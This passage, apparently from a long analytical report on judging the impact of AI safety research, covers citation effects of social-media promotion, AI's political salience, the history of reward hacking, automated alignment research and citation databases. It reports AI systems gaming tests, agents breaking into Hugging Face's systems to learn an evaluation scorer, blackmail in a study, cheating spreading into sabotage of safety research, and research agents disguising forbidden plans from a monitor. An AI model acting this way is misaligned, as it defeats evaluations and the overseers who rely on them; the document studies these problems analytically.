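The accounts choose what to post, so they may pick papers that would have been widely cited anyway. Weissburg and colleagues had peer-review scores for 939 of 7,222 pairs and found no significant difference in scores, which suggests similar quality. They then used the scores to correct for unmeasured differences. A post should not change a review score, but a paper's unmeasured merits should affect both its score and its citations, so any advantage in scores can be subtracted from the advantage in citations. Before this correction, sharing raised a paper's chance of being in the more-cited half by 19 percentage points and its chance of being in the top tenth by 9. The corrected effects were smaller but still above zero. On this evidence, posts do more to help ordinary papers than to create the field's most cited ones.

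The correction works only if review scores reflect what draws the two accounts to a paper. Weissburg and colleagues list "hype" among the hidden factors, and reviewers may not reward it. A catchy paper could then get the same score as its match, appeal to AK, and be cited more than its match whether or not AK posts it.

Random assignment removes that problem, and the experiments that use it have found much smaller effects. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) gave their result in the title, *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. Two medical trials had similar results. In one, *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, a journal posted once about each of 89 randomly chosen articles and not about 88 others. After two years the promoted articles averaged 5.35 citations and the others 7.09, a difference chance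 could easily produce. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval from about 4.7 fewer citations to 1.2 more, so the trial rules out a gain of more than about 17%. Promoted articles had no more website visits or downloads either.

The other trial, *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, randomised 162 articles. The median Altmetric Attention Score was 4 for promoted articles and 1 for the rest. But the two groups did not differ significantly in citations or in the number of people who had saved the article in Mendeley, a reference manager. So promotion raised the score, which counts posts, without any sign that more people read the articles.

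Several differences could explain why the AI study found an effect and the trials did not. The accounts in the AI study, AK and Komatsuzaki, chose which papers to post. They also have large followings among the researchers who write the citing papers, whereas a journal's post that brings no extra visits can hardly bring extra citations. The fields differ too, since AI researchers use X heavily and share work as preprints, often months before formal publication. AK and Komatsuzaki posted half of their papers within a day of release, when few people had seen them and an early lead could grow.

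A trial could separate the effect of AK's posts from AK's choice of papers if AK listed papers worth posting and tossed a coin to decide whether to post each one. Until then, the 1.7- to 2.6-fold difference between the medians is best read as an upper estimate of the posts' effect.

### Attention as a way to change the law

Attention seems to distort other indicators, but there is also a serious argument that it reduces risk directly. A technical safeguard works only at the companies that adopt it, while a law can bind all of them. Lawmakers rarely act on a subject that voters ignore, so a study that no developer uses could still help prevent a catastrophe if it persuades voters and lawmakers to care.

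One experiment bears on the first step, whether reading about such dangers changes minds. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans without a computer science background read excerpts from three texts: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's blackmail study. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if their views of AI's effect on society had shifted as if they had not, which is very strong evidence. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was 37.

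The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the blackmail study. The experiment cannot show which of the three texts had an effect, or whether the change lasted beyond one session. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described AI systems as if they were people. That wording made little or no difference. This weakens the complaint that words like "willing" in headlines cause the harm, although the experiment did not compare two versions of an alarming text.

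Changing opinions is not enough, because voters can agree that something is dangerous and still vote on other issues. Political scientists call an issue's importance to voters its salience. In March 2026, nine months after the blackmail study, an analyst in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* still expected AI to be "background music" in that year's congressional elections. Coverage of the study had evidently not made AI a leading issue by itself.

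AI's salience rose quickly in the autumn. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing in a post that his colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That week, *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* in The New Republic described Democrats loudly demanding regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi, quotes the pollster David Shor as saying that AI's salience had increased as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, although 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking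 it 11th of 16 issues.

Lawmakers responded faster than those rankings might suggest. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had planned to meet one representative, and about six members of Congress came through the room asking how much time was left. A Senate hearing on rogue AI followed. An observer whose account Mowshowitz reprints thought every senator present wanted new legislation and stricter liability for developers. He was pleased by what he heard, and a few senators at one hearing do not represent all of Congress.

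A break-in and a resignation moved voters, while research papers played a supporting part. The release of two powerful models had made AI safety more visible in Washington earlier in the year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Representative Greg Casar took the risk of extinction seriously after reading the book, not a paper. But the Senate's witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and most of the senators reportedly understood research terms such as "misalignment". Without that groundwork, they might have treated the break-in as an ordinary hack. The blackmail study may have contributed to the groundwork, but no one can say how much.

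Whether attention turned into votes is also unclear. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Ten of the 17 candidates backed by Public First, a group that favours stricter regulation, won seats. So did 41 of the 48 backed by its rival, Leading the Future, but many of those ran in safe seats, so neither count is much evidence of how AI affected the vote. Anthropic is a major funder of Public First, which gives critics a reason to see Anthropic's alarming research as lobbying. Mowshowitz answers that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about the danger, which a company trying to spread fear would not do.

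The last step, from political action to lower risk, is the weakest. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that 44 of the 45 completed local votes on data centres went against the builders. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. The campaigns were mostly about noise, the environment and electricity bills. The Center for AI Safety, which wants stronger regulation, expects companies to build elsewhere and to keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. If so, most of voters' direct political action in 2026 would do little about the dangers the blackmail study was meant to illustrate.

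## Reward hacking from 2016 to 2026: a much-cited warning and slow feedback

The blackmail study is little more than a year old, so no one can know yet what it achieved. An older warning concerned reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so disables its vision. They listed reward hacking among five problems that they thought researchers could start experimenting on at once. Ten years later, the problem is well known, but frontier models still cheat on tests.

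### When the score and the goal come apart

A system's policy is the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action in each situation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the 2022 theoretical paper, compares two scores for every policy. The true reward J is what the designers want, and the proxy reward K is what they measure. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies A and B with

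K(B) > K(A) and J(B) < J(A)

so that switching from A to B raises the measured score and lowers the real one. Suppose that an office manager wants clean rooms, but her robot also earns a point for each mess it hides under a rug. Policy A cleans five rooms and hides nothing, so J = 5 and K = 5. Policy B cleans four rooms and hides two messes, so J = 4 and K = 6.

The paper's main result is that this is almost unavoidable. If a system can choose among all possible policies, including random mixtures, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy does each thing. If the proxy's weights differ from the true ones, some change in policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Safe proxies can exist when the system has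 only a limited list of policies. That may be why a flawed score can work well with a weak system and fail with a stronger one, which has more policies to choose from.

### What the 2016 paper expected

Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and more severe as agents worked over longer periods. They compared flaws in a reward function to bugs in a program, which become much more likely as the program gets more complicated. They also thought an agent that had found an easy way to get high reward would tend to keep using it.

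Events have matched these expectations. In 2025 METR reported that recent frontier models sometimes altered the tests or the scoring code instead of doing the task. In August 2026, after investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, METR concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Still, the forecast deserves only moderate credit. It came without dates or rates, so it is hard to say what would have refuted it. It also partly described the present, since agents in 2016 were already exploiting glitches to win video games. Amodei and colleagues worried that a cheating agent would go on cheating, but they missed the important possibility that cheating would spread into unrelated behaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic's researchers described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then began to misbehave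 in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety research.

### Noticed at once

The 2016 paper had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar about nine years after it came out, or about 400 a year. That is about 130 times the average that ETO found for safety articles. The 2022 paper that precisely defined reward hacking gains 40 to 50 a year. The two counts may come from different databases, but that would not explain a gap this large. The 2016 paper is informal and covers five problems in plain language, which gives many more authors a reason to cite it. Many need only a reference for the claim that AI safety is a research topic.

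People also noticed it immediately. OpenAI's announcement on the day of publication, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), mentioned that some of the problems were already turning up in OpenAI Gym, the company's collection of environments for testing agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) called the list a commonly cited taxonomy. It took three of the five definitions, found a real-world case for each, and looked for difficulties that the definitions did not cover.

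A funder can learn little from early attention about a paper's effect on AI risk. After the 2016 warning, it took six years for researchers to formally define reward hacking, and about nine for researchers to document it in frontier models and for a developer to publish a mitigation that it used in its own training. A funder deciding in 2018 whether to support more such work would have had almost no evidence beyond a fast-growing citation count.

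### Papers that wake up late

Other useful papers may have gone unnoticed in the same years. Bibliometricians call a paper a sleeping beauty if it receives few citations for a long time and then suddenly many. Earlier studies found few of them, but they relied on arbitrary thresholds for how long the period of few citations must last and how many citations must follow.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the thresholds with one number, the beauty coefficient B. Plot a paper's citations per year, and draw a straight line from its first year to its best year. For each year up to the best one, take the distance by which the paper falls short of the line, and divide it by that year's citations (or by 1, if there were none). B is the sum:

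B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper that goes from 0 to 50 citations in equal steps over five years has B = 0. One that has none until it gets 50 in the fifth year has B = 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100.

They calculated B for more than 22 million papers and found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 chemistry paper that woke in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, which also woke in 2002, helped found principal component analysis, the method Ren and colleagues used to build their capability score. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest B, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so late success typically comes when another field discovers a paper. When the team reassigned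 the citations in a physics database by Price's rule, high values of B largely disappeared, which means cumulative advantage alone doesn't explain late awakenings.

Ke and colleagues take this as evidence against short-term citation counts. These counts are even less reliable in a new field, where a paper may have few citations because few people are there to cite it. Suppose a field publishes 10 papers in its first year and 1,000 in its eighth, which is roughly how fast safety papers have multiplied at the main machine learning conferences since 2019. If a quarter of all new papers cite one early work, its citations rise from 2.5 a year to 250, though its usefulness to each author hasn't changed. The first three years would account for about 3% of the eight-year total. B would be about 24, not far below the 33 that marks the top 1% in the large study, so field growth alone can make a paper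 look like a late discovery.

However, neglect isn't a sign of hidden value. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), the chance that a deeply sleeping paper wakes falls rapidly the longer it sleeps. A funder who chose safety papers for their obscurity would mostly get papers that stay obscure. Use outside research may be a better clue to a neglected paper's value. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) cites a finding that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented, and asks whether patents cite such papers before scientists do. The equivalent in AI safety would be a developer using a method to train a model before other researchers cite it.

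### Whether the warning helped

Reward hacking became well known but did not go away. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed ten remedies, and none of them has removed the problem. But Amodei and colleagues wrote that fully solving it seemed very difficult, and they expected it to grow with the complexity of AI systems, so it could persist even if their work helped.

A second reading is that the paper laid the groundwork for later fixes, which someone could check by tracing those fixes back to it. One of them is training on human feedback. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested teaching a program to play Atari games from a small number of direct rewards, and the 2017 paper on human feedback, which shares authors with it, did much the same with human comparisons. The idea was older than either paper, though. According to a footnote in the 2016 paper, the discussion drew heavily on an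 informal essay by one of its authors. The same people would probably have run the Atari experiment without the 2016 paper.

The link to Anthropic's work of November 2025 is looser. Amodei and Chris Olah, the first two authors in 2016, went on to co-found Anthropic. Its researchers found that if they told the model during training that exploiting the flaw was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the cheating spread less into other bad behaviour. Anthropic has since used this method, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude. The method isn't among the ten remedies of 2016, though the earlier paper gave researchers a name for the problem and a reason to look for it.

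Other remedies from the list have become ordinary practice. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining several reward functions, isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, and having a second system check the first. All three appear in a 2026 Anthropic study, described below, whose long reference list does not include the 2016 paper. The researchers may have arrived at them independently, since security engineers also use sandboxes, or the ideas may have become so familiar that nobody thinks to cite a source. In the second case, the 2016 paper's citation count would leave out influence that a funder would want to know about.

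The last reading is that reward hacking would have been worse without the warning, but there is only weak evidence that the warning made a large difference. The 2016 paper cites earlier theoretical work on agents that tamper with their own rewards, and developers have a commercial reason to act once customers find that a coding assistant fakes its test results. The spread of cheating into sabotage gives a rough comparison. The 2016 paper had not warned of it, and the researchers who documented it still published mitigations in the same work. But they could do this so quickly partly because people already knew what reward hacking was and had built flawed training environments to study it.

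I think a weak form of the second reading has the most support. The paper helped turn scattered examples into a research problem, and later researchers found most of the specific fixes. How many months the paper saved is unknown, and its 3,661 citations don't help estimate the number.

### Measuring a fix in two days

Feedback can take less than ten years when researchers can measure a failure in a model, because they can apply a fix and measure again, with the untreated model as the counterfactual. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that reduces a model's rate of safety failures, such as flattery, political bias and some jailbreaks, with little human help.

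In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on ten failures, including reward hacking. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result. The agents knew which benchmarks were used for scoring but never saw the test items, and they could not train the small model to copy a stronger one.

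The score is the share of a safety gap that the method closes:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half of its gap to 1.0, since 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed. With shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.40. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero. This makes it harder to win by exploiting one flawed test, which was the reasoning behind combining rewards in 2016.

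Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had at most eight hours each to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. Tests the agents had not optimised for provide better evidence. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The chosen methods also did better in almost all conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour, and they kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

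The study also tested the value of earlier research. The team reran the search for a fix to sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, without the literature survey, and the share closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. With the survey, 98% of the agents' sycophancy methods built on an idea from a single 2023 paper. In principle, someone could withhold one paper at a time and measure how much worse the agents do, which would come closer to a paper's counterfactual effect than any citation count. There are serious obstacles, though. The agents could still search the web, and the model behind them had probably learned about many of the papers in training. The comparison also used only one run per condition, and two runs with nothing removed closed 23.3% and 29.4%, so chance could explain much of the difference.

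### What the share closed leaves out

The 85% is a share of a test score, not of risk, because it doesn't account for how often a deployed model would face such a situation or how much harm would follow. A method could reach the same figure by closing most of the gap on common, mild lies while missing a rare and dangerous one. The earlier doubts about whether safety benchmarks measure what their names suggest also apply here, although using several benchmarks at once helps.

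It also omits most of the loss in general capabilities. The team rejected a method only if it scored clearly worse than the original model on a test of mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. In the appendix to the first version, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The winning fix for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. The later version has a narrower title, and its conclusion claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general capabilities.

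Reporting the best of about 150 methods also inflates the share, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of five points, the top one would look about 13 points better than it was. The unseen benchmark and the conversations therefore give a fairer estimate.

The agents exploited the same weakness, so a study meant to reduce reward hacking, among other failures, also produced it. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the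 monitor caught, and the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to hide.

The most serious omission for reward hacking is that the team did not test whether any of the fixes survive further reinforcement learning, even though models mostly learn to cheat during long runs of it. A fix that disappears after another month of training would get the same score as a lasting one. In the experiment closest to real practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best version scored 65% on the audit it had been optimising for, while the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's usual training, scored 72%. The result suggests a way to make a model safer with fewer resources, but it didn't make the released model any safer.

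The quick loop also works only for failures that someone has already learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on vaguer problems could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe model, and the research would have increased the risk. A two-day experiment in 2026 could cover reward hacking because researchers had spent years describing it and building tests for it. Failures that nobody has described yet still need that slow work, and a funder can't use the share of a gap closed to decide which papers of that kind to support.

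## A dataset of 521 safety contributions: what citation databases miss

Most of the works discussed so far are famous. Studying how citation counts work for the rest of the field requires a list of safety research with a count for every item. A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong came close, with a list of 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. The analyst wanted to know whether safety research needs the most capable AI models, but the list also helps show which work has no citation count.

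### Building the list

The entries come from three surveys of the field, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* posts of 2023, 2024 and 2025. For each entry, a language model recorded the subfield, the AI models used and the kind of organisation behind the work.

The analyst found citation counts, as of 18 August 2026, for 409 of the 521 entries and left the other 112 blank. Blanks were better than zeros because a missing count may mean only that no database lists the work.

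"Highly cited" meant the top quarter by age-adjusted citations, a cutoff of 45.8 citations a year. An eight-month-old paper reaches that with 31 citations, while a seven-year-old paper needs 321. More than half of the entries that the model could score for dependence on capable AI date from 2025, so their citation counts cover less than two years.

### Who wrote the highly cited work, and with which models

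Frontier developers contributed to 36.3% of the 465 entries with a known affiliation, but to 52.0% of the 98 highly cited ones. About 30% of their entries were highly cited, compared with 16% of the other entries. Their entries include papers they wrote with universities.

The model also scored how much each entry's main result depended on capable AI, from 1 to 4. The 2022 paper that defined reward hacking scored 1, because it consists of definitions and proofs. A 2024 method for making models more robust scored 2, because it worked on models well behind the frontier. The blackmail study scored 3, because it tested the strongest models but weaker ones also blackmailed. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* scored 4, because its main result came from o1, then one of the most capable models, and no weaker model in the study showed it.

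| Score | Meaning | All 477 scored entries | 96 highly cited entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | The result needed no AI model, or a weaker one was enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | The result needed a frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The middle row is the least certain. The analyst scored ten entries by hand and agreed with the model on five. The other five were all disagreements between a 2 and a 3. In a sample of 100, the share scoring 3 ranged from 30% to 40% depending on how the instructions were worded. The share scoring 4 stayed at 5% or less whatever the wording, so the claim that few results needed a frontier model is more reliable than an estimate of how many benefited from one.

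Dependence on capable models is easy to confuse with a capability side effect. A paper depends on capabilities if it needed a strong model to get its result, and it has a capability side effect if others later use that result to advance capabilities. The 2017 paper on human feedback, which is too old for this list, would presumably score low on dependence, yet critics of RLHF blame that line of work for speeding up the industry. The blackmail study scored 3 on dependence but seems unlikely to help anyone build a stronger model.

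The analysis also calls the highly cited entries "important", although it describes citations as a weak proxy for importance and the dataset contains no other measure. The table therefore shows only that much-cited work depends more on capable models. One possible reason is the mix of subfields. Papers on evaluations and benchmarks, which other researchers cite whenever they run the tests, typically scored 3. All 43 theory papers scored 1 or 2, and few readers may need to cite a proof.

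### What the 112 blanks could change

An entry without a citation count cannot be in the highly cited group, but it is still in the full list that the group is compared with. The two therefore differ both in how often people cite the work and in whether its citations can be counted.

If all 112 blanks came from known organisations other than frontier developers, removing them would leave 353 entries, of which frontier developers would have 169, or 48%. Their 52.0% share of the highly cited work would then be about four points higher rather than 16, and chance could easily produce a gap of four points. Similarly, if all 112 had scored 1 or 2, entries with those scores would make up 53% of those with a count, and the gap between that share and the highly cited group's would shrink from 20 points to 9.

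Those are extreme assumptions. If the blanks were mostly articles on companies' own websites, frontier developers' lead would be larger than reported. The direction of the error depends on what kind of work citation databases miss.

### A field of 608 papers or 56,000

The size of the whole field also depends on the database and the definition. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus, a subscription database that indexes a pre-selected list of publications. They looked for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords from 1995 to June 2025, and analysed 608 publications with 3,971 citations between them. (Their text also gives 6,071, but only the smaller figure fits their average of 6.53 per paper.)

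*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that warned about reward hacking, had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar, almost as many as this entire field. Its title contains one of the two search phrases, and Azmi and colleagues cite it in their literature review. But the most cited paper in their data has only 104 citations, so the 2016 paper can't be there. It was probably excluded because it came out as a preprint, not in a journal or at a conference. The RLHF papers are probably missing because their titles don't use either phrase.

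The search also returned work from other fields. The fifteenth most cited item is a review of methods for estimating the state of aircraft batteries. The University of Louisville ties with Oxford as the most productive institution, with 25 publications each, and one Louisville researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, has 25 publications himself.

ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, about 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 worldwide. The American articles average 48.1 citations each, or about 569,000 in total, over 140 times the total that Azmi and colleagues found for all countries over three decades. Carnegie Mellon University has 646 articles in ETO's data and 17 in theirs.

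Much of the difference comes from the definition. ETO counts research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, which includes work on explaining a model's decisions, removing bias, and coping with unusual inputs. Staff labelled sample articles, which the team used to build a classifier to sort the rest. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, ranks eighth among companies by number of articles, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten.

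The same definition normally excludes research agendas, and is less likely to include public policy research or articles whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. It might therefore exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sets out five problems for others to work on. The other study missed that paper because of where it appeared.

Safety articles have more citations on average than AI articles in general, but "safety" here covers a broad field that includes a great deal of work on bias and reliability. Research on catastrophic risk is a small part of that field, and the classifier does not separate it out, so the average is weak evidence about how often that research is cited.

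Even one organisation's figures may not be comparable over time. ETO's earlier edition covers 2018 to 2023 and includes 45,000 articles, of which 30%, or about 13,500, had American authors. The later edition covers a period of the same length starting a year later, but it includes fewer articles with American authors, even though American output was growing. ETO must have changed its data or its way of counting in between.

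### One paper, several counts

Databases also give different citation counts for the same paper. Google Scholar crawls the web and indexes anything that looks academic, while Scopus and Web of Science select their sources. *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues, 2020) compared the six databases by how many citations each found to 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006. Together they found 3,073,351 citations. Google Scholar found 88% of these, Microsoft Academic 60%, Scopus between 54% and 60%, and Dimensions 54%. COCI, which is built from reference lists that publishers make public, found 28%, partly because large publishers such as Elsevier and IEEE had kept theirs closed.

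The sample came from Google Scholar's list of classic papers, which may have biased the comparison in its favour. A higher count also isn't always more accurate, since a crawler that accepts anything academic-looking will include weak or unreviewed documents. But Google Scholar also found about nine in ten of the citations in each of the other databases, so it mostly adds to their counts.

Preprints cause some of the largest gaps, and AI researchers rely on them heavily. A paper may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a corrected version, and a database has to treat these as one work. Martín-Martín and colleagues describe an earlier study of journal articles still awaiting formal publication. Microsoft Academic found two to five times as many citations to these articles as Scopus did, mostly because it merged the preprint with the later version.

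A database that doesn't merge the versions of a paper can greatly undercount its citations. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex. OpenAlex, a free database that many researchers use because they can download it in bulk, records the paper's versions separately.

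The gap is smaller for a typical paper. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a study of research by companies, matched 42,255 papers between OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Semantic Scholar's count was 1.9 times as high on average, but the median ratio was 1.4, so a minority of papers with very large gaps pulled the average up. The comparison excluded papers with no citations in OpenAlex, so it misses the worst cases. The study could not establish which database was right, and kept OpenAlex.

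Citation counts are too low by different factors for different papers, which can change how the papers rank. The factor is 1.4 for the median paper and 32 for "Attention Is All You Need", and the level of agreement also varied between companies. A funder who compares two institutes in OpenAlex may therefore be comparing how well OpenAlex merged their papers.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would still be far ahead of the 2022 reward hacking paper after a typical disagreement between databases, but a gap of 20% or 50% between two papers could disappear or reverse in another database.

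*Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) is more encouraging about recent publications that all three databases hold. For these, OpenAlex records about as many references per paper as the two commercial databases, so the citations among them should be about as complete. Publications that only OpenAlex holds have fewer recorded references, either because they cite less or because OpenAlex fails to read some of their reference lists. In the latter case, it misses citations from the informal literature in which much safety work appears.

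### Work outside the databases

Much safety research never appears in a journal, at a conference or on a preprint server. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered alignment research by hand for *Understanding AI alignment research*. They found 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum (a curated discussion site), 707 papers on arXiv (the main preprint server for AI), several hundred reports, and posts from more than a dozen blogs. Work on theory, value alignment and governance tended to appear on the forum, and applied work on arXiv.

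A post can be a few paragraphs long, so three posts to one paper doesn't mean three times as much research. But the split affects citation counts, because a theorist's forum post gets no entry in a database such as Scopus, and links to it from other posts aren't counted as citations anywhere. Theory also scored lowest on dependence on capable models, which makes the second of the two extreme assumptions about the 112 blanks more plausible.

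Frontier developers lose citations in a different way, by publishing research on their own websites. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, publishes many of its main results as long web articles on its site, Transformer Circuits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAlex omits papers that appear only on company websites and that it held no papers from Anthropic, so it can't be used to compare Anthropic's research with a university's.

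System cards are missing even from datasets built to cover what citation databases miss. Strauss and colleagues deliberately excluded them, although the blackmail result first appeared in a system card.

ETO's figures also omit articles published only in Chinese, so they undercount China, the second-largest producer, by an unknown amount.

Some research never becomes public. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a broad fall in public AI papers between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that the company had slowed its releases to protect its competitive position. But the fall was across generative AI research, and the company's turn towards products may also explain it, so it isn't direct evidence that DeepMind withheld safety results.

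Unpublished safety work can make its own developer's models safer, but secrecy reduces its effect because other developers can't adopt a method they haven't read about. A published method with 50 citations might protect the models of five companies, while an unpublished one might protect only one company's. Citation counts therefore understate the effect of unpublished research, but the missing citations don't show that it would have ranked near the top.

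### Partial repairs

The most direct fix is to collect the missing papers by hand. Strauss and colleagues downloaded lists of research from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites, added them to the OpenAlex records, and searched Google Scholar by title for citation counts. They still had no count for 43 papers.

One of the papers missed was the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. The dataset contained an earlier version under a different title, with no citations attached. OpenAI's total in the dataset was 17,709 citations, so including the paper would have raised it by about 73%. When a few works hold most of the citations, a nearly complete list can still give the wrong total.

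Repairing the data can also introduce a bias. In the repaired data, companies' papers average 78 citations and universities' papers 22. If Google Scholar supplied counts only where OpenAlex had none, most of the scraped company papers would have counts from Google Scholar, which finds more citations, and most university papers would have counts from OpenAlex. That can't explain the whole difference, because DeepMind's papers average 72 citations even though the team did not add papers from its website. But it could exaggerate the lead of OpenAI, whose papers average 278, and Anthropic, whose papers average 131.

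Hand-built bibliographies, such as the *Shallow Review* posts behind the 521 entries and the collection by Kirchner and colleagues, help most with theory and forum posts. But they include only works their compilers know about. When Kirchner's team noticed that their list of arXiv papers thinned out after 2019, they trained a classifier on the papers they had and ran it over arXiv's AI section. It added 4,621 papers to the original 707, which cut the forum's share of the combined total from three quarters to less than a third.

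Given one alignment paper and one paper that an alignment paper had merely cited, that classifier gave the alignment paper the higher score about 75% of the time, so some of the additions must be mistakes. The field looked like an ordinary branch of computer science when the program chose which work to include, whereas most of the work seemed to be on a forum when a person chose.

For posts, the closest equivalent to a citation is a link from another post, which LessWrong lists. Counting these links would measure attention to theory posts that citation databases miss. But links take less effort than citations, and most come from the same small community, so a post with 40 links hasn't had the same effect as a paper with 40 citations. Forum votes have the same drawback, and only a later review by people who have read the posts can show whether the votes went to good work.

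A fairer way to fill the 112 blanks would be to rank each entry among works of its own kind and age. A post in the top quarter of posts by links could then be treated as equal to a paper in the top quarter of papers by citations. This would remove the penalty for publishing on a forum or a company website, but it would assume that the top quarter of posts is as good as the top quarter of papers, which nobody has tested. It also wouldn't help with unpublished research, which has no readers outside the company to link to or cite it.

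## Inspect and other safety software: what downloads and stars show

Citation databases also mostly miss safety software, because people who run a program often don't cite it. Servers log each download, though, and GitHub shows how many users have starred a project. These counts seem closer to use than citations are. Inspect, a program for testing AI models, has millions of downloads a month, so it is a good case for checking how much closer these counts are.

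### How Inspect runs a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for serious dangers, wrote Inspect for its own evaluations. It released the code in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use it for almost any purpose, and announced the release in *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect*.

According to the documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's software, users build an evaluation from a few standard parts. A dataset holds the test items, such as questions with their correct answers. A solver sets how the model works on each item, which may mean just answering, holding a longer conversation or using tools. A scorer then marks the result by comparing it with the right answer or by having a second model grade it.

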